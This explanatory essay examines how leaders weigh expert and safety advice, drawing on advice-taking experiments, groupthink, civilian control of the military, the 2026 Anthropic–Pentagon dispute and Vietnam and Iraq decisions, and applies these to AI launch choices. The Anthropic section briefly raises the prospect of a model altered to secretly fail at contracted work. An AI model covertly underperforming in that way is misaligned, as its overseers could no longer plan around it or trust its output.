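If a chief executive gets to the bottom of 20% of safety questions and the staff get to the bottom of 90%, the staff in effect decide 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of them. If the chief executive manages 60%, the staff's share falls to 36%. They also have less reason to investigate, since their findings matter less often. Aghion and Tirole describe this as a trade-off between the subordinate's initiative and the superior's control. (Peter Feaver's model of military obedience also turns on how closely superiors monitor.)

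OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could have a lot of real authority without a veto if the company's leaders are busy and trust it. Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency and reputation among the things that affect a subordinate's real authority. A launch date creates urgency, which leaves an executive less time to second-guess the safety team, but also less time to second-guess the product team, which may recommend the opposite.

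The outcome also depends on what happens by default when neither the chief executive nor the staff learn enough to choose, which has an 8% chance in the first example (0.8 × 0.1). Aghion and Tirole assume that no project goes ahead in that case, but a company that has already announced a release date may launch by default.

### Experiments on power and advice

The models so far involve people who reason well about each other's motives. Psychologists have found that people also underuse advice when the adviser has no motive to mislead them. In the usual experiment, participants estimate some quantity, see another person's estimate and then give a final answer. Researchers measure the "weight of advice", the share of the distance the participant moves:

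(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Someone who first estimates 100, hears an adviser say 200 and settles on 130 has moved 30% of the way toward the advice. If the two are equally well informed, the person should usually move 50%, because averaging the estimates cancels some of their errors. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. They moved 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

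Power seems to make people less willing to take advice. The first study in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) looked at 208 people about to start a graduate business course, most of them still in full-time jobs. Co-workers gave those who reported more power at work slightly lower ratings for taking advice. The raw correlation was weak (−0.09) and could easily be chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the co-workers had known the person and whether they thought the person a good leader. Co-workers also rated people they considered good leaders as much more open to advice.

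See and colleagues then tried to make some people feel powerful. They asked 254 adults to guess the value of coins in photographs of jars, and randomly assigned them to write about a time they had power, a time they lacked it, or their recent meals. Everyone then saw another person's answers, which were correct to the nearest dollar. Participants who had written about having power were more confident in their first guesses, though no more accurate, and moved less towards the advice. In a similar experiment, 126 students estimated university tuition fees using real advice of varying quality. The high-power group's final answers were off by $10,015 on average and the low-power group's by $8,748, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

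Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, used the same writing task and found much larger effects. They also varied the adviser's expertise. In one experiment with 199 students, some were told that their adviser had scored in the top 5% in an earlier session. High-power participants ignored these experts in 56% of their judgements, and low-power participants in 7%. Expertise made no detectable difference to the high-power group. They argue that an expert threatens a powerful person's standing, which leads that person to compete. When high-power participants were led to feel cooperative towards the adviser, they gave experts more weight than novices.

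The table compares how far participants moved towards the advice in three of these experiments.

| Experiment | Task | Low power | Control | High power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues, 254 adults | Coins in jars | 28% | 26% | 19% |
| See and colleagues, 126 students | Tuition fees | 25% | None | 19% |
| Tost and colleagues, 132 students | Coins in jars | 63% | None | 14% |

Two of the experiments used coin jars and nearly the same writing task. The difference between the high-power and low-power groups was just under half a standard deviation in one and about 1.4 standard deviations in the other. An effect as large as the second is hard to believe when participants only wrote four or five sentences about a memory.

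Francesca Gino's involvement is another reason to give Tost and colleagues' results less weight, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Many Co-Authors, a project that asked Gino's co-authors who had handled the data in their joint work, lists her as involved in collecting it for all four of the paper's experiments, though nobody has vetted the answers. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after an investigation found that she had manipulated data in at least four studies, according to The Daily Beast's *Harvard Fires Star Business Professor for Faking Her Findings on Honesty*. Gino denies falsifying data. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled against her lawsuit over the decision, as Chen (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Sides With Harvard, Ends Francesca Gino's Tenure Lawsuit*. The paper on power isn't one of the four that the blog Data Colada examined when it published its evidence.

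Later work leaves the basic effect in some doubt. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Van Swol and co-authors reproduced it in 2019 only for advice that participants had turned down and then received anyway. There are also doubts about the writing task. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) describes an online experiment with 1,632 people, in which this kind of exercise made participants much more likely to guess the hypothesis than real control over lottery tickets did. Power affected how much risk people said they would take but had no significant effect on the risks they took for money. Khademi and colleagues did not study advice, and Tost and colleagues paid participants for accuracy, so the objection doesn't apply directly to the Tost study.

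Power probably reduces advice-taking a little in some settings. See and colleagues found a reduction of six to nine percentage points, which is a better guess at the size of the effect than the 49 points Tost and colleagues found, though even six to nine could be too high.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Executives who worry about too much agreement sometimes ask someone to play devil's advocate and argue against the plan, whatever that person privately thinks. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a real dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. They tested three versions of the role, varying what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The real dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any version of the devil's advocate. In a companion study, a devil's advocate tended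 to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed.

The likely reason is that listeners know a devil's advocate may not believe the objection. In the cheap-talk model, a person who objects on instruction would have objected whatever the risk, so the listener learns nothing about the risk from the fact that they objected. The objection can still contain a good argument, which the listener can judge on its merits.

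Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reached a similar result in 2002 with 201 employees and managers, a more relevant sample than students. They gave groups of three a business decision, and the groups usually looked for information that supported the option they already preferred. Including someone who preferred a different option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. A safety specialist who opposes a launch should therefore do more to reduce the bias than a colleague told to argue the specialist's case.

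### Groupthink

Groupthink, the best-known theory of excessive agreement, was set out by the psychologist Irving Janis in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). Janis argued that members of a close-knit group under pressure can come to care more about staying unanimous than about judging their options realistically. They keep doubts to themselves, treat silence as agreement and shield the leader from unwelcome facts. His leading example was the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He contrasted it with the Cuban missile crisis a year later, when many of the same advisers argued more openly and did better.

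The evidence for Irving Janis's theory of groupthink is weak. Janis picked famous decisions whose outcomes he already knew, which makes it easy to find bad process behind bad results. Experiments have not reliably supported the theory's core claim, that close-knit groups make worse decisions. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers found that cohesion made no clear difference, but groups whose leader pushed a preferred solution early proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller concluded in a 1993 review that research had given the full theory little support.

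The part about leaders has held up better than the part about cohesion, and it fits Prendergast's model, in which people conform once they know what the boss thinks. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) reaches a related conclusion with a model in which people feel pleasure or dread when they think about the future, so they are tempted to ignore bad news. Denial spreads when one person's denial makes things worse for the others, because the truth then becomes more painful to face. In a hierarchy, the leader's decisions affect everyone below, so both realism and delusion tend to spread from the top down. Employees with large shareholdings in an AI company have this kind of stake in their chief executive's judgement.

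### What carries over to a launch decision

Launch decisions differ greatly from laboratory experiments in which students guess at coins. Kämmer and colleagues point out that laboratory advisers are usually anonymous, that participants decide within minutes and that adviser and decision-maker have no past or future relationship. A chief executive knows the head of safety, has heard earlier warnings and will need this person's help again. A launch decision also has no known right answer to check against.

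The tendency to underuse advice may not apply to executives' release decisions. It is strongest when people estimate quantities, and Kämmer and colleagues found weaker evidence for it when people choose between options, as an executive does at a launch meeting. In some choice tasks, people relied on advisers more than the advisers' records justified. An executive might therefore resist changing a risk estimate from 2% to 5% but readily accept "don't launch" from someone they trust.

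Some findings seem more likely to apply. People who have already formed an opinion give advice less weight than people who haven't, and groups give it less weight than individuals do. Both conditions hold for an executive team that has agreed on a release date and announced it. Safety staff will probably have more influence if executives hear from them before setting the date, even if there is less evidence then. Kämmer and colleagues also describe a study in which advisers gave more supportive advice when they expected the listener to be defensive, as the yes-men model predicts.

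How staff present their advice matters too. In the studies that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, people tended to prefer advice based on formal analysis to advice based on intuition. They also tended to prefer information about the options to a recommendation alone. They didn't dislike advisers for admitting uncertainty, but they lost trust in advisers who were very confident and turned out to be wrong. These findings are another reason to give executives a range, but they also suggest that a specialist who relies mainly on experience may be less persuasive.

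Field research on chief executives mostly covers whether they seek advice, not whether they follow it. Chief executives with longer tenures seek less advice. Companies whose chief executives reported seeking more strategic advice had higher returns, though executives at successful companies may simply have more time to ask. In one study that Kämmer and colleagues cite, managers who saw power as a responsibility took more advice than those who saw it as an opportunity.

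## Civilian primacy and the duties of an expert adviser

An executive can understand a warning, weigh it carefully and still reject it. Armed forces have long faced the question of what an adviser should do then. Under civilian primacy, elected leaders who may never have served can overrule generals with decades of experience.

### The right to be wrong

The political scientist Peter Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn explain why civilians have primacy in a 2021 article that the National Defense University includes in its course reading for senior US officers. Civilian leaders have the final say because voters can choose and remove them, and because the Constitution and the law make them responsible, not because they are wiser than officers. Their authority doesn't depend on good judgement, so they keep it even when their judgement is bad. Feaver calls this the "right to be wrong".

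In 2022, eight former secretaries of defense and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking post in the US military, endorsed the idea in an open letter. They wrote that civilian leaders have a right to insist on a policy that later proves to be a mistake, even if others warned against it.

An officer may predict the course of a war better than the president, but that gives them no special standing to say whether winning is worth the deaths. Officers also see only part of the question. Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reminded the armed forces that national security is "but one aspect of a much larger set of choices".

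The right has limits. Officers must refuse an illegal order, courts can rule an order illegal, and Congress controls military spending. The open letter also says that leaders should give officers ample opportunity to express doubts, and must take responsibility for what follows. But Feaver and Kohn write that officers must obey a legal order even if leaders never consulted them.

### Huntington, Cohen and Feaver

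Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) argues that civilians should decide whom to fight, when, and how much to spend, and that officers should decide how to fight. Officers accept civilian authority, and in return civilians leave professional military decisions to them. American military schools still teach this as the normal arrangement.

How a war is fought often affects whether it is worth fighting. Bombing a particular bridge might bring another country into the war, for example, so a president may want to choose the targets. Feaver and Kohn argue that the line between military and civilian matters lies wherever civilian leaders put it at any given time. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) adds that officers must keep earning their autonomy through competence and character.

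Technical and business decisions are just as hard to separate at AI companies, where testing a model for six more weeks also delays the launch.

Eliot Cohen rejected Huntington's clean division in *Supreme Command* (2002), a study of four wartime statesmen, including Abraham Lincoln and Winston Churchill. Cohen argued that leaders should conduct an "unequal dialogue" with their officers, questioning them closely about military operations and then deciding. An executive who followed this advice might ask safety staff which test result came closest to changing their recommendation, and what they would have done with another month. All four statesmen were unusually able, though, and Milburn objects in *Breaking Ranks* (2010) that the theory ignores officers' value as a check on less able leaders.

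Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) instead treats civilian leaders as principals and officers as their agents. A principal has an agent act for them, as a homeowner does with a builder. The agent may want something different and usually knows more about the work. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that an agent can "work", by doing what the principal wants, or "shirk", by failing to do so. A general who puts great effort into obstructing an order is therefore shirking.

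Officers in this model obey when they expect resistance to cost them more than it gains. If G is the gain from resisting, C the cost of punishment and p the chance that civilians detect the resistance and punish it, an officer complies when

p × C > G.

Suppose an officer gains 3 units by resisting an order and loses 5 if punished, and civilians punish all the resistance they detect. The officer resists if the chance of detection is below 60% and complies if it is above 60%, because at 60% the expected loss is 0.6 × 5 = 3, which equals the gain. The expected loss is 2 at a 40% chance of detection and 3.5 at 70%.

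Detection deters resistance only if leaders act on it. If they punish only half of the resistance they detect, the expected penalty is just 2.5 even when detection is certain, and the officer always resists. Leaders can watch more closely, but that takes time and money. They can also try to reduce the gain from resisting by persuading officers or appointing people who already agree with them. If the gain fell to 1, a 20% chance of punishment would make the officer indifferent.

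The model explains why officers obey, but obedient officers don't necessarily give good advice. A leader who appoints only like-minded officers will have less resistance to punish but will also hear fewer warnings. Punishment can also silence officers who would have objected honestly before the decision.

### What an adviser owes

Despite their differences, most writers on the subject agree about an adviser's basic duties. The adviser must be candid, which Feaver and Kohn describe as telling bosses what they need to hear instead of what they want to hear. This includes raising awkward questions after a president has signalled a preference. The advice must also be complete. US law requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to present the range of military opinion, and other members who disagree with the chairman can present their own views. Finally, the adviser must carry out a lawful decision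 faithfully, even one that seems too risky.

Feaver and Kohn add that advisers should recognise when they have made their case. Pressing on after the leader has understood the objection damages the relationship without adding information, though some officers believe they should go beyond advising to "advocating" and even "insisting". Kohn also warns officers against deliberately frightening civilians to get the outcome they want.

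Civilians have duties in return. Kohn tells them to keep asking questions until they get answers they can understand, and not to use the military to avoid blame when a decision goes wrong.

### "Best military advice"

Senior American officers often say that their job is to give "best military advice". James Golby, an army officer, and Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official, criticize the phrase in *Why “Best Military Advice” is Bad for the Military* (2018). The laws that set out senior officers' duties do not use the phrase, and no one speaks of "best military exercises" or "best military tactics".

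They object partly because "best" makes military advice sound superior to civilian advice, and more certain and unanimous than it usually is. It can also turn a recommendation into an ultimatum. A president who rejects the "best" advice looks reckless if the story leaks, and a leak is more likely because the phrase makes a good headline.

Golby and Karlin also think the phrase encourages officers to give the wrong kind of advice. It suggests that officers can work out a purely military answer without considering politics, but force is useful only if it serves a political goal. It also implies that there is one right answer, when leaders need several real options. Peter Rodman, a former assistant secretary of defense, used to ask for something between "doing nothing and thermonuclear war". An officer who has given the "best" advice may also feel that the job is done, although policy usually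 takes many rounds of discussion and has to change as events do.

Golby and Karlin want officers to present distinct options, each with its costs, risks and timetable, and to say whether a judgement is based on formal analysis or is a "gut call". They praise Dempsey's 2013 letter to a senator, which described five ways of using force in Syria and the dangers of each. They also warn against presenting lists of options in which only one is workable.

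Safety staff could use much of this. They might set out what a month's delay, a release to vetted users and a full release would each involve, and estimate the risk of each, instead of saying "our best advice is not to release". This would help an executive who wants to reduce the danger without abandoning the launch.

But a list of options can also weaken a clear warning. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Listing a colder launch as an option would have made it seem more reasonable than they thought it was. Feaver and Kohn say that leaders have a right to hear about the options they prefer, if only to see how bad those options are. An adviser who includes such an option should therefore say plainly that they oppose it.

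### Dissent, slow-walking and resignation

Writers disagree most about what officers may do after losing an argument. HuffPost's *Should General Dempsey Resign?* quotes a US Army rule that Army professionals "do not engage publicly in policy advocacy or dissent". Feaver and Kohn call the same idea "speaking up, not speaking out". They accept a duty to disobey illegal orders, but not one to disobey legal orders that an officer considers immoral, because people's moral standards differ.

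Milburn, then a Marine lieutenant colonel, argued that officers have a duty to disobey a legal order if it is likely to harm the nation, the military or their subordinates and its benefits don't clearly outweigh the harm. Officers swear to defend the Constitution and, unlike enlisted troops, don't swear to obey their superiors. Milburn also thinks that sometimes only an officer is in a position to prevent a disaster, since Congress may neglect its duties and courts may act only after the damage is done.

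Milburn surveyed 20 officers at the Marine Corps War College, and all said there were circumstances in which they would disobey a lawful order. A third preferred indirect methods, such as leaking to trusted journalists or "slow-rolling", which means carrying out an order as slowly as possible. Milburn rejects these methods. Unlike an officer who refuses openly, one who secretly slow-rolls an order doesn't accept the consequences or give the leader a chance to reconsider, and may be wrong about the order.

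| Response to a lawful order | Feaver and Kohn | Milburn |
|---|---|---|
| Giving Congress a personal opinion | Required if Congress asks | Acceptable, and officers may seek a hearing |
| Leaking or slow-walking | Wrong | Wrong |
| Resigning silently | Wrong, though Kohn allows it in an extreme case | Unlikely to achieve much |
| Resigning publicly | Wrong | Acceptable as a last resort |
| Refusing openly | Wrong | Sometimes a duty |

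The case against resignation depends on how leaders would respond if it became common. Feaver and Kohn expect that presidents would choose senior officers for their pliability, trust them less and consult them only for show. Some presidents might give in to avoid a politically damaging resignation, which would give unelected generals a veto over policy. Milburn answers that generals like their jobs, so they would rarely give up their careers over a policy.

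Yingling (2010) replied in *Breaking Ranks?* that Milburn was challenging the constitutional principle on which every other liberty depends. Feaver had already rejected the idea of officers as a check on politicians, writing that a democracy doesn't give the military that job.

A more specific weakness of Milburn's test is that it requires an officer to judge whether an order's benefits to the nation outweigh its harms, when civilian primacy exists to give that judgement to elected leaders. Milburn is more persuasive about methods. When dissent is open, the leader at least learns that a problem exists, and some public criticism may be compatible with civilian control. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that such criticism should be nonpartisan and professional, avoid personal attacks and show that the critic understands who has the final say.

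### Does the principle apply to a company?

A chief executive who hears from specialists before deciding on a release is somewhat like a president hearing from generals, and some of the reasons for civilian primacy apply. When one person decides, everyone knows whom to hold responsible. Giving every specialist a veto would also stop many useful releases. If five specialists each wrongly and independently objected to 10% of safe models, their vetoes would block about 41% of them (1 − 0.9⁵).

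Safety staff also know only some of what matters to a release decision. A biosecurity specialist may know exactly how a model could help someone make a virus but little about what it could do for hospitals, or what a competitor is about to release. Nobody elected the specialist either, so an executive's lack of a public mandate doesn't give the safety team the authority to decide.

But the right to be wrong depends on elections, and the public doesn't elect chief executives. A board appoints them, and investors who dislike their decisions can sell their shares. A hospital has no comparable option if a criminal uses the model to attack it. Executives also profit from approving a release. A president earns the same salary whether or not the country goes to war, whereas an executive who owns 1% of a company gains $100 million if a launch adds $10 billion to its value.

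Companies also lack some of the institutions that make it tolerable for military officers to stay silent in public. Top officers promise under oath, before the Senate confirms them, to give Congress their personal opinion if it asks. Feaver and Kohn can tell officers not to go to the press partly because officers have this lawful outlet. The case for expecting a company's safety staff to keep quiet is weaker when they have fewer such outlets.

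Some of the adviser's duties therefore apply to safety staff more fully than others. Candour and completeness apply in full, because no executive can decide well without them. The objection to slow-walking applies too. A specialist who secretly prolongs a test to prevent a launch may be wrong about the danger, and executives who find out will distrust the next honest request for more time.

Feaver and Kohn's rule against resigning hardly applies to researchers at AI companies. They worry that generals would use the military's prestige to defeat a choice made by elected leaders, and a company's executives aren't elected. Their prediction that resignations lead to more pliable advisers may still hold, since an executive who fears embarrassing departures has a reason to hire safety staff who won't make trouble.

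It is harder to judge whether safety staff should carry out lawful decisions they disagree with. A company can't function if engineers reopen every decision they lose, and employees have agreed to do a job. But requiring decisions to be lawful is a weaker safeguard where few laws cover the danger. Executives have a good claim to the right to make mistakes about a price or a product that nobody buys, because the company bears most of the loss. That claim is much weaker when the mistake could kill people who had no say in the decision.

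### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An elected government has a better claim than a chief executive to decide what risks the public should bear. In 2026 the Pentagon made a related argument against Anthropic, but the dispute was about how the military could use a model, not whether to release one.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. *Pentagon-Anthropic Clash Reaches Inflection Point* (2026) reports that on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned Dario Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms. It also carries a headline reporting that the Pentagon's technology chief called the company's limits "not democratic". Amodei refused. In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally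 uses for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

Wildeford writes in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that the military's authority over how it uses its tools is fundamental to civilian control, and that Raytheon doesn't tell the Pentagon which targets to hit with its missiles. If every contractor could impose "moral vetoes", private companies would together limit what an elected government could do. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) makes a similar point about Ford, which built bombers in the Second World War without asking to review target lists.

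On this argument, the objection about unelected executives also counts against Anthropic. If Amodei has no mandate to impose risks on the public, it's hard to see how he would have one to set military policy.

However, a company that declines to sell something isn't commanding the armed forces. A company that hasn't agreed to a contract doesn't have the duty to obey lawful orders that comes with a general's rank. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* calls the affair a procurement disagreement, in which the government can buy from someone else. Congress is also part of civilian control, and it could decide by law whether the military may use AI for the purposes Anthropic objected to.

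Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one law was unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*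 (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her distinction resembles Milburn's between open refusal and slow-rolling, since the Pentagon can plan around a limit it knows about but not around a model that secretly fails to do what it should. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered part of the contract.

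Neither court decided whether a company must accept the government's terms as a matter of civilian control. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, but the court had not announced a decision by the start of December. The Pentagon has been moving its classified work to other companies' models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, in an interview reported by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

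In this dispute, elected leaders wanted fewer restrictions than the company did, which also complicates the hope that elected government would make AI companies more cautious. Civilian primacy gives those leaders a right to be wrong about restrictions too. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that companies can't keep their promises to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a blacklisting, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) describes how a think tank aligned with President Trump cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI in support of the Pentagon. If courts accept such statements as evidence against the company that made them, executives will have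 a reason to discourage safety staff from writing candidly about risk.

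## What happened to military advice in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan

Elected leaders may overrule their generals, but they can do so sensibly only if they know what the generals think. In Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, other people sometimes softened, reframed or leaked military advice before the president decided. At other times the president heard the advice clearly and rejected it.

### Vietnam, 1964–65

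In early 1964 South Vietnam's government was losing ground to the Viet Cong, communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to expand the American role. His formal military advisers were the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made up of a chairman and the heads of the armed services. Johnson rarely consulted them as a group and heard mostly from Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman.

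*The Greene Papers* (Greene, 2015) describes one occasion when Johnson did ask the chiefs directly. General Wallace Greene, who led the Marine Corps, took notes of a White House meeting on 4 March 1964. Taylor recommended selective attacks on North Vietnam and said he didn't expect a stronger communist reaction. General Earle Wheeler of the Army "vaguely supported" him. Johnson then asked Greene, who expected the attacks to lead to a major campaign like the Korean War, with some risk of a world war. Greene thought the president's real choice was between withdrawing and fighting much harder, because carrying on as before would be a "slow bleed". Johnson told Taylor that he agreed with "The Marine General".

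If Taylor alone had summarised the chiefs' views, Johnson might not have learned that they disagreed about the danger of a wider war. Nicholas Schlosser, who edited Greene's papers, writes that Taylor regularly discouraged dissent and presented his own views as if all the chiefs shared them. Greene blamed Taylor and McNamara more than he blamed Johnson, but his notes are one man's account, and he resented both Taylor and McNamara.

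Johnson shaped the advice too. Two days before that meeting, he phoned McNamara, asked for a short memo on Vietnam and began telling him which courses of action it should list, according to the transcript in Investigating U.S. History's *Lyndon Johnson and 1960s Political Culture*. He also had an election to win in November. In *Dereliction of Duty*, a review of the book of that name, Braestrup quotes him telling the chiefs that a decision would have to wait until after the election.

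#### Three options, with the favourite in the middle

The range of choices narrowed that autumn. The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes an October paper with five options, two of which involved negotiation without any new military pressure. By November, when officials briefed Johnson, there were three. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House* lists them:

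- A: carry on, but retaliate for major attacks
- B: a "hard/fast squeeze", with increasingly intense attacks on North Vietnam
- C: a slower squeeze, meant to bring about negotiations

All three options involved attacking North Vietnam in some circumstances. Option C looked moderate because A was weaker and B was harsher. *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers* (Ford, 1964), a critique written on 21 November, already referred to C as the recommended option.

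The officials may have sincerely thought C was best, but whoever chooses the outer options also decides what the middle one will be. Suppose an AI company's staff offer an executive three choices: cancel a model, release it next week with new safeguards, or release it today with none. The middle choice seems prudent, but a three-month delay might be better than all three.

Agreement among advisers before a meeting can narrow the choice further. In July 1965 McNamara proposed a large increase in troops. The State Department's *Notes of Meeting* show that before Johnson entered the room, senior officials were already discussing how to announce the decision. One suggested that the secretary of state issue a "statement of total unanimity". When Johnson arrived and asked about alternatives, Under Secretary of State George Ball argued against the increase.

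In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops*, Johnson wrote that he and his advisers discussed Ball's approach "for a long time and in great detail" but that Ball had not offered a viable alternative. The day after that discussion, Greene told the president that winning would take five years and 500,000 troops. On 28 July Johnson announced an increase from 75,000 to 125,000 troops, with more to follow if needed.

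#### McMaster and his critics

In *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), H. R. McMaster, then an Army major, argued that Johnson and McNamara deceived Congress and the public and kept the Joint Chiefs at a distance. He also blamed the chiefs, arguing that rivalry between the services stopped them from offering a coherent alternative or objecting forcefully. The book drew on once-secret tapes and transcripts and had an extraordinary influence on officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dereliction of Duty* (1998).

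Other sources assign the blame differently. The foreword to *Chairmen in Crisis* (Poole and Andrade, 2013), an official military history, says that the failure to give effective advice was "in good part" the chairman's. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *In the Mind of McNamara*, a hostile review of a recent McNamara biography, the biography says McNamara and Johnson were right to reject the chiefs' proposals for escalation.

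Greene's notes support McMaster's account that the chiefs were divided and that their advice was filtered. They fit less well with the idea that Johnson went to war because nobody told him what it would involve, since Greene told him in person. Passing on all the chiefs' advice also might not have kept the war smaller, since Greene himself wanted "systematic destruction" of targets in North Vietnam. Whether or not any of the chiefs' plans were good, Johnson needed to know that they disagreed, because their disagreement showed how uncertain the forecasts were.

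### Shinseki's estimate

On 25 February 2003, about three weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, a senator asked General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, how many troops it would take to control the country afterwards. Shinseki said "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers", citing Iraq's size and ethnic tensions. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told Congress that the estimate was "wildly off the mark" (Schmitt 2003, *Pentagon Contradicts General on Iraq Occupation Force's Size*). He said he found it hard to imagine that keeping order would take more troops than winning the war.

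The Pentagon assigned 148,000 troops to Iraq. The Center for Public Integrity notes that a 1999 Defense Department war game had also called for hundreds of thousands. It adds that an official Army history later concluded the force was large enough to destroy the regime but too small to build the state Washington wanted in its place. More troops might not have prevented the insurgency. The occupation authorities also disbanded the Iraqi army, which left many trained men without work.

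Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, conceded in 2006 that Shinseki had been right, but said that commanders had not asked for more troops. *Rumsfeld blames the generals for poor pre war planning* (2008), published by the left-wing outlet AlterNet, replies that Rumsfeld had resisted generals who wanted a larger force. Both accounts could be true, because commanders who know that their boss wants a small force have a reason to ask for one, as in Prendergast's model of yes-men.

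Shinseki retired on schedule that June, and the press had named his likely successor more than a year earlier. The administration did not fire him for the testimony, though many people believe it did. Other officers could still see that a senior civilian had publicly ridiculed a general for answering a senator's question.

### When overruling the experts worked

By late 2006 sectarian violence was killing thousands of people a month in Iraq. General George Casey, the commander there, wanted to keep handing responsibility to Iraqi forces, and the Joint Chiefs worried that sending more troops would exhaust the Army. President George W. Bush sent about 30,000 more troops anyway and replaced Casey with General David Petraeus. Violence fell sharply. Iraq Body Count, which records deaths from press and official reports, counted about 26,000 civilians killed in 2007 and 10,000 in 2008.

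Peter Feaver examined Bush's decision to order the Iraq surge in *The Right to Be Right*. "Professional supremacists" think the main danger in wartime is that civilians won't listen to the military enough, while "civilian supremacists" worry more that civilians won't direct the war firmly enough when officers disagree. Feaver concluded that neither camp's advice would have worked. Deferring to the commanders would have meant no surge, and if Bush had simply ordered one, the generals might have revolted and destroyed political support for it. Bush spent weeks persuading the generals, partly by agreeing to enlarge the Army and Marine Corps.

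Feaver worked on Bush's National Security Council staff at the time, so he had inside knowledge but also a stake in the verdict. Duck of Minerva's *Civ-Mil Relations in the 21st Century* reports that the journalist Tom Ricks attacked the article, and that Richard Betts and Michael Desch each published a response. Owens's *Our Generals Almost Cost Us Iraq* is harsher on the military than Feaver's article. Citing the journalist Bob Woodward, Owens says senior officers kept working against the surge after Bush had decided on it.

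The surge may not have been the only cause of the fall in violence. In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro found that it worked together with the Sunni Awakening, in which former insurgents began to fight alongside US forces. They thought neither would have been enough alone.

President John F. Kennedy's decision in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is an even stronger case. The Joint Chiefs urged air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade and negotiation, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Historians later learned that over 40,000 Soviet troops were on the island, about four times the American estimate, and that they had short-range nuclear weapons, so an invasion could have started a nuclear war.

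One good result says less about who judged well than people tend to assume. Suppose that advisers give a plan a 30% chance of success, the leader gives it 70%, and an observer thinks each estimate equally likely to be right. The leader goes ahead and the plan succeeds. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the leader's estimate was right rises only from 50% to 70%:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

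The advisers may well have been right about the odds. A fairer test is what each side knew at the time and whether the leader understood the objection. Kennedy also did well by that test, because he asked the chiefs how the Soviet Union would respond to an attack.

### Afghanistan

In August 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, wrote a confidential assessment warning that the war would probably fail without more troops. *The Washington Post* published it in September, while President Barack Obama was still reviewing the strategy. McChrystal's request for about 40,000 more troops soon became public too. In October he publicly dismissed a narrower strategy like the one Vice President Joe Biden favoured. Then someone leaked cables in which the US ambassador, Karl Eikenberry, opposed a large troop increase.

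The leaks made it harder for anyone to change their mind. If Obama approved fewer troops than McChrystal had requested, he would be seen to reject his own commander in the middle of a war. McChrystal could hardly accept fewer without seeming to give in, and Eikenberry now had to work with people who knew he had argued against their plan.

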